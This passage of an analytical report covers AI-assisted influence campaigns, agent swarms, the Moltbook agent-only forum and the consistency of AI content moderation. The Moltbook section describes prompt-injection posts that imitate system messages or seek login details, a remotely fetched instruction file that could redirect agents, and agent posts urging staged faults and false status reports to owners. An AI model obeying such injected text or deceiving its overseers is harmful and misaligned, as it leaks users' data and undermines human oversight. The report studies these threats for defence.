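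| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | Wrote headlines and stories in fixed batches | Wrote the programs and chose the political line | Category Three |
| Fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute" | OpenAI | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Copied academic articles and built the website | Low Category Three |
| Armenian election network | Meta | Made personas and videos | Ran media brands and promoted real articles | About 9,600 Facebook and 10,400 Instagram followers |
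| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose the talking points and arranged broadcasts | Category Four |
| "Dark Clark" | Bot Mutiny | Mostly wrote internal reports | Ran a research centre and its staff | Category Five |

The operations in which AI did the most work did not spread the furthest. The network of news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic examined drew little visible response. By contrast, the radio operation already had a station, and Dark Clark had employees and a named institution. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI rated Category Five, although AI wrote little of its campaign material.

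Seven cases cannot prove a general rule, especially since the companies chose which ones to publish. The companies' ratings are also not strictly comparable. OpenAI gave the think tank a low Three because there were some signs of a real audience. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them.

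Still, the pattern fits what Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, argued two years earlier as an investigator at OpenAI. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, distribution.

### The argument about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that agents are a particular worry because they might solve the distribution problem. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

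Each of these properties removes a weakness of older bot networks. A bot that appears the week before an election and posts only slogans is easy to dismiss. An agent with a memory could spend a year in a gardening group, remember who has been ill, and mention politics only once people trust it. Older networks also tended to post the same text from many accounts, which made them easy to find, but a model can word the same point in many ways.

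A swarm's ability to adapt could matter even more. It can try many versions of a message, see which ones get replies or shares, and produce more of those. A human team can do this too, but more slowly and with only a few messages at a time. If this worked, a campaign would not need a good propagandist at the start, because it could find effective messages by trial and error.

The last step in the argument is that swarms could create a false consensus. People judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what those around them seem to think, and they give a view more weight when many people seem to have reached it independently. A swarm could fake that independence. A member of a town's Facebook group who sees thirty neighbours oppose a new clinic might conclude that the town opposes it, even if none of the thirty gives a convincing reason. On this view, the persuasiveness of a single comment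 is a poor measure of the danger. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to plant text for future models to learn from, as the Pravda network seems to do.

The 2026 campaigns had some of these properties: they worked across platforms with little oversight, the agents coordinated their messages, and the Iranian accounts had identities that lasted for months. There is much less public evidence that the agents adapted. In the Malaysian operation, which managed about 1,000 fake accounts, the operators' dashboards recorded likes and views for each target, and this data could have supported trial and error. But nobody has shown that agents in these campaigns got better at influencing people over time, which is what would distinguish them from a cheaper bot farm.

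### Coordination in a simulation

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can coordinate a campaign without human guidance. They simulated a social network with 50 agents. Ten worked for an influence campaign and 40 played ordinary users, and all could post, share and follow one another.

The researchers ran the campaign under three arrangements. In the simplest, the ten agents had the same goal but did not know who else shared it. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised, they discussed strategy and voted on what to do. As the arrangements became more organised, the agents shared one another's posts more, their messages became more alike, and the campaign's hashtag spread faster and lasted longer.

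Agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as much as agents that discussed and voted. An operator may therefore need only a list of accounts and a goal, not a sophisticated command system. We can't tell from the simulation whether the campaign would have convinced anybody, because the 40 ordinary users were also language models, and a model picking up a hashtag is weak evidence that a person would.

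Anthropic's own tests suggest that agents still had limited abilities in early 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the tests on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two scenarios in which Anthropic scored the model against 70 success criteria. With its normal safety training, the model refused from the start and completed almost nothing. Anthropic concluded overall, and outside evaluators agreed, that the model was more capable than earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It could not effectively manage personas and networks or coordinate content delivery by itself.

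That is hard to reconcile with officials' reports that agents on freely available models handled every stage of real campaigns. The most likely explanation is that agents can carry out a stage without doing it well. For example, an agent may be able to open an account and post on it but not build a following, and people who knew the campaigns called them crude. Results like Anthropic's also go out of date quickly, so the tests are better evidence about the campaigns of early 2026 than about what agents can do now.

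### Finding accounts that act together

Since a well-written fake comment may look identical to a real one, platforms mostly look for coordinated behaviour. Meta removes networks because their operators work together under false identities to mislead people, whatever the accounts post. Typical clues are accounts created in the same few weeks, websites on the same server, and many accounts sharing the same link at the same moment. Anthropic first noticed the network of 70 news sites when its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

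One coincidence proves little, but repeated ones add up quickly. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 5% chance of sharing the same story within three minutes of each other on any given day. The chance that they do it ten days in a row is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. A platform has to compare a great many pairs, however. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so the number of innocent pairs it should expect to flag is

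$$5\times10^{11}\times0.05^{10}\approx 0.05.$$

If the platform required only eight days in a row, it would flag about 20 innocent pairs. Real accounts are also less independent than this calculation assumes. Supporters of the same football club or party react to the same news at the same time, and activists may openly agree to post together. A rule strict enough to spare them will miss some fake networks, and a looser one will lead to wrongful removals.

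Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to escape this kind of detection by varying their wording and timing. Agents can do that, but to make a view look popular, the accounts have to push it at roughly the same time, and the more independently they behave, the weaker the effect. In the simulation, the better-organised campaigns were also more synchronised and more uniform, and investigators look for both of these signs. A swarm that spread its work over months would be harder to catch.

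Meta believes that behavioural detection still works against operations that use AI. It may well be right, but it can only judge by the networks it has caught, and it has an interest in concluding that detection works. In the fraud chapter of its report, Meta also describes finding about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant, that were mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they looked old enough to be trustworthy. This is a warning, because a dormant account posts nothing for a content filter to examine. IntelEye's purchase of 10,000 accounts suggests that an operator can skip the stage at which new accounts look most suspicious.

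Companies also catch operations through tips. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and a tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner led it to the one in the Central African Republic. If operators move to open-weight models on their own hardware, AI developers will have fewer tips to give, and platforms will have to rely more on what the accounts do in public.

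### Whether the campaigns change anyone's mind

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion. A good deal of evidence supports the sceptics. Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement, and the content that reached the most people did so through state media with existing audiences. Sellek has a motive to play down what IntelEye did, but his remark that its agents had little success fits this pattern.

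Even content that people do see may have little effect. The passing arguments in Velez and colleagues' chatbot study moved opinion by only about one percentage point. If all 80,000 followers of the Iranian accounts were American voters and reacted to the same degree, about 800 people across the country would have changed their minds. This estimate is rough because the accounts also commented where non-followers could see them, and Velez's participants were in a study rather than on social media. But the true figure would have to be many times larger to affect a national election.

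Research on an earlier campaign supports this. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched the survey answers of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency that could have appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and these were mostly strong Republicans, whose views had little room to shift further in that direction. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

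This is strong evidence against large effects so far. It is weaker evidence about future campaigns, because the Internet Research Agency's accounts did not learn from their results or hold long conversations, and sustained conversations worked best in the laboratory. The evidence also comes from operations that somebody caught. If better campaigns are harder to catch, the known ones are less competent on average than the rest.

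Some harms do not depend on mass persuasion. Anthropic rated the operation that impersonated an Iranian activist at only Category Two, but its operators had compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories, and sent a fabricated news story to more than 30 of the activist's contacts. A deception aimed at a few dozen people under a repressive government can be very serious, yet it will rate low on a scale that measures how far content travels.

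### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would link exposure to opinion. Platforms know which users saw a fake account's posts. If they shared that information safely with researchers, the researchers could survey those users and compare them with similar people who had not seen the posts. This has to be a large study, because the likely effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

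$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For the effect that Velez and colleagues found, $d=0.034$, that is about 13,600 people in each group. If only one person in ten in the exposed group had really seen the posts, the average effect would be a tenth as large and the study would need a hundred times as many people. An ordinary opinion poll taken after an election therefore can't settle the matter in either direction. Eady and colleagues' sample was also too small to rule out an effect of this size.

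Another problem with comparing exposed and unexposed people is that those who see political accounts differ from those who do not. An experiment would avoid this. Researchers could show some consenting participants a feed in which several invented accounts agree with one another, and show others the same arguments from a single account. They should ask participants what they believe and what they think most other people believe. The theory of false consensus predicts that beliefs about other people's opinions will change first, so a study that asks only about personal opinions could miss the effect.

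If agents adapt by learning from their audience, a campaign's later posts should get more response from real people than its earlier ones, even after allowing for growth in followers. The platforms could check this now, because they hold the posts and engagement data for the networks they have removed, including the Iranian one.

An estimate of how many campaigns go undetected would also help. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams of investigators could do something similar. If one finds 40 campaigns, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is $40\times30/20=60$. The teams have found 50 between them, so an estimated ten have escaped both. The method works only if the teams search independently. At present they share tips, and a campaign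 that is good at hiding from one team is probably good at hiding from the other. Both problems increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

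## Moltbook, a forum where agents write and moderate

Moltbook is a forum launched on 28 January 2026 by Matt Schlicht, who runs the software company Octane AI. He reserved posting, commenting and voting for AI agents and allowed people only to read. People have nevertheless passed as agents there, the reverse of what agents did in the campaigns described earlier. The forum works much like Reddit, with communities called submolts and votes that add to an account's "karma".

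Within days, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and drafting manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta bought the site six weeks after the launch.

### How agents join, and the founder's bot

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. To join, the owner gives the agent a file of instructions and confirms ownership with a post on X. The instructions add Moltbook to the agent's scheduled wake-ups. In the copy on ClawHub, a directory of OpenClaw add-ons, the agent waits at least four hours between checks, then fetches a file from Moltbook's website and follows it. A copy on skills.cat sets the interval at 30 minutes. At each check, the agent loads new posts, and the model decides whether to post, comment or vote. The site also suggested topics, such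 as something the agent had helped "your human" with that day.

Schlicht built the site with his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which ran on a Mac mini he had bought for it, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. The Week's *Moltbook* quotes NBC News as reporting that he then "largely handed the reins to his own bot", and quotes him as saying that the bot looked at all the new posts, made announcements and welcomed members. Built In's *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild* describes the site as "partly run and moderated" by the bot. The forum's rules allowed warnings, removals and permanent bans.

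The first-hand evidence about the bot is therefore mostly Schlicht's description. It shows that the bot moderated the site, but not which rules it applied, how often it removed something or how an owner could appeal. Schlicht could presumably overrule the bot, since he owned both the site and the computer it ran on.

One of the moderation failures is easier to document. On 31 January, 4,999 almost identical posts appeared within a single minute, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, which could still download the posts almost two weeks later. The moderation bot may have hidden them without deleting them, but this is the easiest kind of spam to catch, and a simple limit on posts per minute would have stopped it without any AI.

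The agents' votes did not make up for this. On Reddit, downvotes push many bad posts out of sight before a moderator sees them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that downvotes were nearly absent on Moltbook and that karma had little to do with quality. It also found no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

### How much of the content was harmful

10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and had a language model label them. The model first separated out the benign posts, then sorted the rest into three classes of harm. A post that fitted several classes went into the most serious one.

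| Class | Share of posts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 81.72% | Ordinary discussion |
| Manipulative | 12.88% | Fear appeals, false authority, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric |
| Toxic | 3.70% | Insults, harassment, hate speech |
| Malicious | 1.48% | Scams, theft of login details, harmful software |
| Harmful, class missing | 0.22% | |

The model classified 18.28% of posts as not benign, but it put most of those in the manipulative class, where its labels are least reliable. A role-played manifesto against humanity would count as manipulative even if it endangered nobody. When specialists checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this class, and 10a Labs warns that the class may be too broad.

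Two accounts that one person probably controlled, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, also inflated the total by publishing 7,179 spam posts on 31 January. If the model labelled all of these posts as harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts, and the harmful share without them would be 15.6%.

The malicious class is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed its posts, which make up about one post in 68. However, its second-largest group consists of predictions that civilisation will collapse, which hardly fit a class meant for technical attacks. Malicious posts often appeared in ordinary discussions of tools and trading, so an agent looking for technical help could easily come across one.

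### Posts that carry instructions

Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a post, can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the posts it is reading as one stream of text. Moltbook is unusually exposed to it because every agent that loads a post is a possible target.

OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and can access files and messaging apps (Fortune, 2026), so an agent that obeys a malicious post could leak private data. Some of the spam on 31 January imitated a hidden system message just to make agents upvote and follow the spammer. Other posts were attempts to obtain login details, or to get agents to install a stranger's software or send their traffic through a stranger's server.

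Estimates of how common such posts were vary with the definition. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a Simula Research Laboratory count that found prompt injection in 2.6% of content. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study that found language prompting some action in 18.4% of posts, but that would include harmless advice to try a programming library. Neither figure measures how often agents obeyed, and 10a Labs measured only what agents were exposed to. How often agents obey matters most, because injections do no damage if every model ignores them.

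An AI moderator also has this problem, because it has to read a post to judge it. Clawd Clawderberg had more power over the forum than any other agent, and if it did look at every new post, anyone could put text into its prompt by posting.

The joining instructions created a similar weakness by telling agents to fetch a file from the site every few hours and follow the commands in it. Anyone able to change that file could have redirected every agent that did this. ClawHub has flagged its copy of the instructions as suspicious.

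### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Five days after Schlicht started work, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, then found that anyone could open the site's database, which linked those agents to about 17,000 human owners. That is an average of

$$\frac{1{,}500{,}000}{17{,}000}\approx 88$$

agents each. The typical owner probably had far fewer. The site did not limit the rate of registrations, so one person with a short script could add thousands. Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), in a copy dated January, allowed each X account to claim only one agent. Either the site did not enforce this or many of the registered agents never had a confirmed owner. Most also did nothing visible: Li found posts or comments from only 55,932 accounts in the first fourteen days.

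The database also contained the keys that agents used to log in. 404 Media reported on 31 January that an outsider could use them to take over any agent on the site and post in its name. Readers therefore cannot tell from the account alone whose agent wrote a post from those days, or whether an agent wrote it.

The site went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February and replaced all the keys. Later that month it introduced a test for new posts, a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve faster than a person. A person can pass by giving the puzzle to a chatbot, so the test shows that a language model was available but doesn't rule out that someone told it what to post.

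### Estimating human influence from timing

Li tried to find out which accounts people were steering. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between posts,

$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average interval and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. An account that posts like clockwork scores 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The result was 15.3% autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% in between.

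The 54.8% is a share of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, not of activity. It represents about 5,400 accounts, or just under a tenth of those Li observed.

The method also has trouble with ordinary agents, because they do not post at every check. Suppose an agent posts at each check with probability $p$, regardless of what it did before. Its score is then

$$\text{CoV}=\sqrt{1-p}.$$

An agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. One that posts at a quarter of its checks scores 0.87 even with no human intervention, and a few unusually busy days could push its score above 1. A change of schedule could do the same, and the schedules in the two copies of the joining instructions differ by a factor of eight.

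A script that a person runs on a timer can also be mistaken for an autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main comment sample, often within seconds of one another, and Li attributes them to scripts under human control. Regular timing is a sign that software is posting, but it can't be used to determine who decided what the software should post.

Li had no accounts of known origin to test the method on and relied mainly on the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people came back first. But this contradicts another passage in the paper, where Li writes that timer-driven agents resumed before human operators returned.

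The shutdown could also have made regular agents look irregular. For example, an agent with 19 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would have an average interval of six hours and a standard deviation of about 8.7, which gives a score of roughly 1.5. Unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown, this agent would count as human-influenced because the site was down. That would also help explain the 87.7%, since accounts that returned quickly had often posted before the shutdown.

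The 54.8% figure is therefore too fragile to use as an estimate of the share of accounts people were steering. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which examined about 47,000 early posts, had called attribution on Moltbook "fundamentally ambiguous", and Li's method does not really resolve that ambiguity.

### Norms of their own, or a show

Li argues more broadly that people staged the episodes that made Moltbook famous. Li traced six popular themes to their first posts, and none came from an account with clearly regular timing. The talk of consciousness, the crustacean religion and the cryptocurrency promotion all started with accounts that posted irregularly. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. But irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement, and a theme can fade because the novelty has worn off.

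The finding about the phrase "my human" is more convincing. The site's own instructions contained similar wording, so the agents' constant use of the phrase may not be a custom they developed among themselves.

Some evidence suggests that Moltbook behaves like a community. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and found several patterns familiar from human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. A feed that favours popular posts could produce much of this behaviour without any shared norms. The agents also formed few relationships. In Li's data, only about 1% of the links between commenters went both ways, compared with 20 to 30% in human networks.

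Agents learning a standard from one another and keeping to it would be better evidence of a norm. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites findings that agents drift from their assigned personas towards the kind of content that gets upvotes, which might be partial evidence of this.

In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) looked for shared attitudes over a longer period, using more than a million posts collected up to April 2026. They searched for general claims about humans and had a language model label the claims. They had to drop sentences that mentioned only "people", because agents often used the word for one another.

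Of 5,248 sentences that judged humans, 68.5% concerned competence, and about 73% of all the judgements were negative. Agents typically complained that humans are slow, miss things and cannot check work at a machine's speed. Another 5,695 sentences described humans without judging them in these terms, and most were neutral. The sentences the search found came from only about 1.4% of posts, so contempt for humans was a small part of the forum, even allowing for phrases the search missed.

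A separate keyword search found a few more worrying posts. Some described human supervision as a leash, and others recommended managing owners through staged faults and false status reports. Commenters sometimes agreed. To see whether hostile language spreads, Xu and colleagues tracked insults such as "meatbags" in 36 posts that had comments. In 11 of them, commenters reused that kind of insult, and five of these commenters had never used one before. This is very little data, and a model often repeats words already in its prompt. A better test would be whether those agents used the insults weeks later in unrelated discussions.

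So the evidence for independent norms is weak, but the claim that people staged most of the forum depends on an unreliable measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* places the site somewhere between AIs imitating a social network and AIs having one. Most likely, people wrote the personas, the site suggested topics, models trained on human forums produced similar posts, and some people added stunts and scams of their own.

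### Questioning a suspect agent

A moderator who cannot trust an account's posts could question the agent behind it. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Bot-Mod to do this in *Moderation by Interrogation*. The system considers five possible intentions: ordinary participation, hidden advertising, pushing a political or ideological agenda, extracting information, and spam.

Bot-Mod first estimates how likely each intention is from the post alone. It then asks up to three questions. One concerns how the agent came to write the post, which it may not have prepared for. Another asks for details that a moderator could check, and the last makes a confident accusation and invites the agent to correct it. After each answer, the moderating model calculates how probable that answer would be from an agent with each intention. The estimate for intention $t$ changes according to

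$$P_{\text{new}}(t)\propto P_{\text{old}}(t)\,e^{\beta(\ell_t-\mu_t)},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability of the answer's words under that intention, $\mu_t$ is the usual value for answers to that kind of question, and $\beta$ sets how much weight an answer gets. An answer that fits hidden advertising unusually well therefore raises the estimate for hidden advertising, however innocent it sounds.

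The main score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well a system finds malicious agents and identifies their intention. Bot-Mod scored 0.736 on communities like those used to tune it and 0.684 on unfamiliar ones. Without its questions, using only the posts, it scored 0.610 and 0.604 respectively. The questions helped most with comments, which are short and contain less information.

Al-Lawati and colleagues also tested a simple way to evade the system, telling malicious agents to act innocent under questioning. The system caught 71% of these agents in the familiar communities, up from 67%, apparently because sudden protests of innocence do not resemble ordinary answers. The share caught by a language model that simply judged the same kind of conversation fell from 64% to 53%.

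False accusations are a bigger obstacle. Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless agents in the familiar communities. Over 40% of the agents in the test were malicious, which is probably far more than on most forums. If 500 of 10,000 agents were malicious, Bot-Mod would catch about 336 of them and wrongly flag about 865 harmless ones, so about seven in ten flags would be mistakes. It might be accurate enough to choose accounts for a person to review, but not to ban them automatically.

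Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on agents they built from small models and invented personas. On the real Moltbook, an owner could answer the questions personally or train an agent to pass. Bot-Mod looks for bad intentions, so the retired chef with the garlic oil would probably pass its interview. Its designers acknowledge that it does not account for agents that have harmless instructions but cause harm by accident.

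### After Meta's purchase

Meta announced its purchase of Moltbook on 10 March 2026 without giving a price. DW reported that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Within a week, Meta had cancelled every agent's key. To reconnect an agent, its owner had to pass a human-verification check and accept new terms.

Moltbook's January terms made agents "responsible for the content they post" and owners responsible for monitoring them. Making agents responsible achieved nothing, because an agent has no money to pay damages and no reputation to lose. Under the new terms, users are "solely responsible" for their agents, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*.

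Moltbook is still running. By 6 June it claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, but only 206,839, about 7%, were human-verified. Meta should have a better idea of whom to hold responsible for the verified agents, but verification does not show whether the owner or the model determined a post's content.

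## Reddit's Rules Hub and the consistency of AI moderation

Rules Hub is a Reddit tool that uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's rule. Reddit announced it on 5 August 2026, after testing it for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities. Reddit's volunteer moderators still write their communities' rules and decide how much of the enforcement to automate, whereas Moltbook's founder handed a whole forum to his own bot.

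Reddit has over 130 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). If most of those communities adopt Rules Hub, one company's software will interpret the rules of tens of thousands of forums. The tool's value will depend partly on whether it treats similar posts alike.

### From a written rule to a removal

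Unlike Automod, Rules Hub works from rules written in plain language. Moderators choose which rules it enforces and what happens when it finds a violation. It can send the post to the moderators' queue, filter it (on Reddit, this normally means hiding it until a moderator has looked) or remove it. Moderators can also test a rule on older posts before switching it on and read logs of why the system acted (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

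On the cooking forum, a preview of the rule "no unsafe food advice" would show which of last month's posts the model would have removed. This is a decent check for wrongful removals. If the model leaves up all of $n$ harmless posts, its true rate of wrongful removal is probably below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced a mistake at least 95% of the time. For 300 harmless posts, that means a rate probably below about 1%.

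Missed violations are harder to find this way. If two posts in a hundred break the rule, 300 old posts contain only about six violations, and the moderators may have overlooked some of those. The polite garlic oil reply could easily be one they missed.

A logged reason can help a moderator decide whether a removal was right, but it may not be what actually led to the removal. *xList-Hate*, a February 2026 paper on detecting hate speech, notes that most explanations from the language-model systems it reviewed are produced after the fact or point to individual words.

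It is less clear how much users will learn when their posts are removed. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Reddit's Post Guidance tool warns people before they publish a link that breaks a community's rules, and another tool suggests removal reasons to moderators. A warning is better for users than a later explanation because they can still fix the post. In a statement quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026), Reddit lists "unclear removals" among the barriers that new users face.

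Reddit does not appear to have published error rates for Rules Hub. It could have calculated some from the tests, at least where moderators reviewed the model's decisions and reversed those they disagreed with.

### What moderators think of it

There is little evidence of how moderators reacted. Scott quotes two of them in *Reddit mods*, a design firm's newsletter. One wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. The other told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Both comments came from an announcement thread, where unhappy moderators are probably more likely to write than satisfied ones.

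Still, the complaint about the eight rules is plausible, because enforcing many rules requires facts that aren't in the post. Enforcing a limit on self-promotion requires knowing what else the author has posted. For a ban on undisclosed AI, a moderator needs to know whether AI wrote the text, which even human moderators could not tell in the Zurich experiment.

Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod, although Reddit still aims to move communities to it. Horne reports that Reddit does not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. For now it is available to newly created communities, and Reddit plans a wider release later in 2026. Reddit has also promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested replacements with moderators, and to keep Automod's other functions.

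Reddit also hopes that better detection will let communities rely less on minimum account age and karma requirements. These requirements block many honest newcomers, but as Scott points out, they also stop people who open new accounts to evade bans. A model that reads one post at a time has little information to distinguish between the two groups.

### Measuring agreement

Most posts on most forums break no rule, so two moderators can agree on nearly everything while disagreeing about what to remove. For example, if two models each remove 10 of the same 100 posts but have only five removals in common, they still agree on 90 of the posts.

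| | Model B removes | Model B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model A removes | 5 | 5 |
| Model A keeps | 5 | 85 |

The models agree on 90 posts, which sounds good. But two models that each removed a random tenth of posts would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of posts on which two moderators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each removes something, then

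$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o=0.90$ and $p_e=0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.44.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.44 describes what authors would experience much better, since half of those whose posts model A removed would have kept them under model B.

Kappa does not measure correctness. If both models leave the garlic oil reply up, they agree about it, and both are wrong.

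### Different models

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the largest comparison of moderation systems. It tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million English sentences built from templates. A typical hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call to act against the group. Other sentences were neutral or friendly. The systems were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

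Each system scored sentences from 0 to 1. On the same hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

These gaps do not necessarily lead to different removals, because the systems flag posts at different scores. OpenAI's service seems to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so if both gave a post 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it. Kappa, calculated from the systems' yes-or-no verdicts, would be a better guide to how often they would treat a post differently.

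Some gaps are too wide for any sensible threshold to explain. For friendly sentences about members of the alt-right, a far-right movement, Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. For sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. But most systems gave ordinary friendly sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02.

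A community could reasonably ban slurs in every context, including friendly sentences, or ban only hostile speech. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see what standard each would apply by default. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the vague question. A moderator using Rules Hub could remove that part by writing "no slurs, even in jokes or quotations".

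The language models in this experiment are now well out of date, and template sentences lack the irony and coded language of real posts. But it isn't clear that the problem has been solved. *xList-Hate* still describes marked disagreement between language models on the same content. The four models that rated articles about politicians for bias in the Grokipedia study also differed widely, although that was a different task.

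Reddit communities that use Rules Hub may well share the same model, so inconsistency between models matters more across platforms. One site could remove a post that another site with the same rule would keep. The inconsistency would also matter within Reddit if the company replaced its model.

### Different instructions

A model's verdict can also depend on parts of the prompt that should be irrelevant. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model* (2025) tested this by giving four language models the 16 Myers-Briggs personalities and having them label posts from three collections of hate speech. The personality significantly affected the labels. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave substantially different answers under different personalities.

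On one of the collections, many combinations of model and personality also disagreed with the human labels in more than 70% of cases. If the only choices were hateful and not hateful, random guessing would have matched the labels more often. The people who built that collection separated hate speech from language that is merely offensive, and the most likely explanation is that the models counted both as hate. The differences between personalities are better evidence of inconsistency, because the posts and the model stayed the same.

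The wording of a rule is a more realistic problem for Rules Hub than a personality type, which no sensible moderator would give it. This experiment did not test wording. A forum might write "be civil", "no personal attacks" or "criticise ideas, not people", and its moderators might mean the same thing by all three. A comment such as "only an idiot keeps garlic oil in a cupboard" is hardly civil, but whether it attacks a person depends on whether somebody in the discussion has just admitted to doing it.

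Moderators could use the preview to find such cases before they cause trouble. They would run each wording on the same old posts and read only the posts on which the verdict changed. If the verdict changed on 12 of 500 posts, those 12 would show where the rule was ambiguous. A different verdict is a fault only if the moderators meant the wordings to be equivalent. For example, "no insults" and "no insults aimed at members" should produce different results.

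### Retraining and updates

Equally accurate models trained on the same data can still disagree about individual posts, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* using a popular detector of toxic language, a much smaller kind of language model than those behind today's chatbots. They trained it 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as the published detector.

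At least two copies of the detector disagreed on 34% of posts across four collections. In a repeat with 16 copies of another detector, the figure was 24%.

Gomez and colleagues overstate the inconsistency when they compare this to a judge who decides 34% of cases by flipping a coin. A post counts towards the 34% even if only one of the 35 copies disagrees with the rest, so the figure would rise if the researchers trained more copies. Two randomly chosen copies disagreed on 8.3% of posts, which is a better measure of how often retraining would change a verdict.

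The two figures together show how lopsided the disagreements were. If a share $q$ of the copies would remove a post, the probability that two random copies disagree about it is about $2q(1-q)$. This probability averaged $8.3/34.2\approx0.24$ among the contested posts, so $q$ is about 0.14 or 0.86. A typical contested post therefore split the 35 copies roughly 5 to 30.

An 8.3% disagreement is also more serious when the models flag few posts. If each copy flagged half of the posts, kappa would be 0.83. If each flagged only a tenth, as in the earlier example, it would be 0.54. Test collections contain a far larger share of toxic posts than an ordinary forum does, so the same disagreement rate could mean much weaker agreement on a forum.

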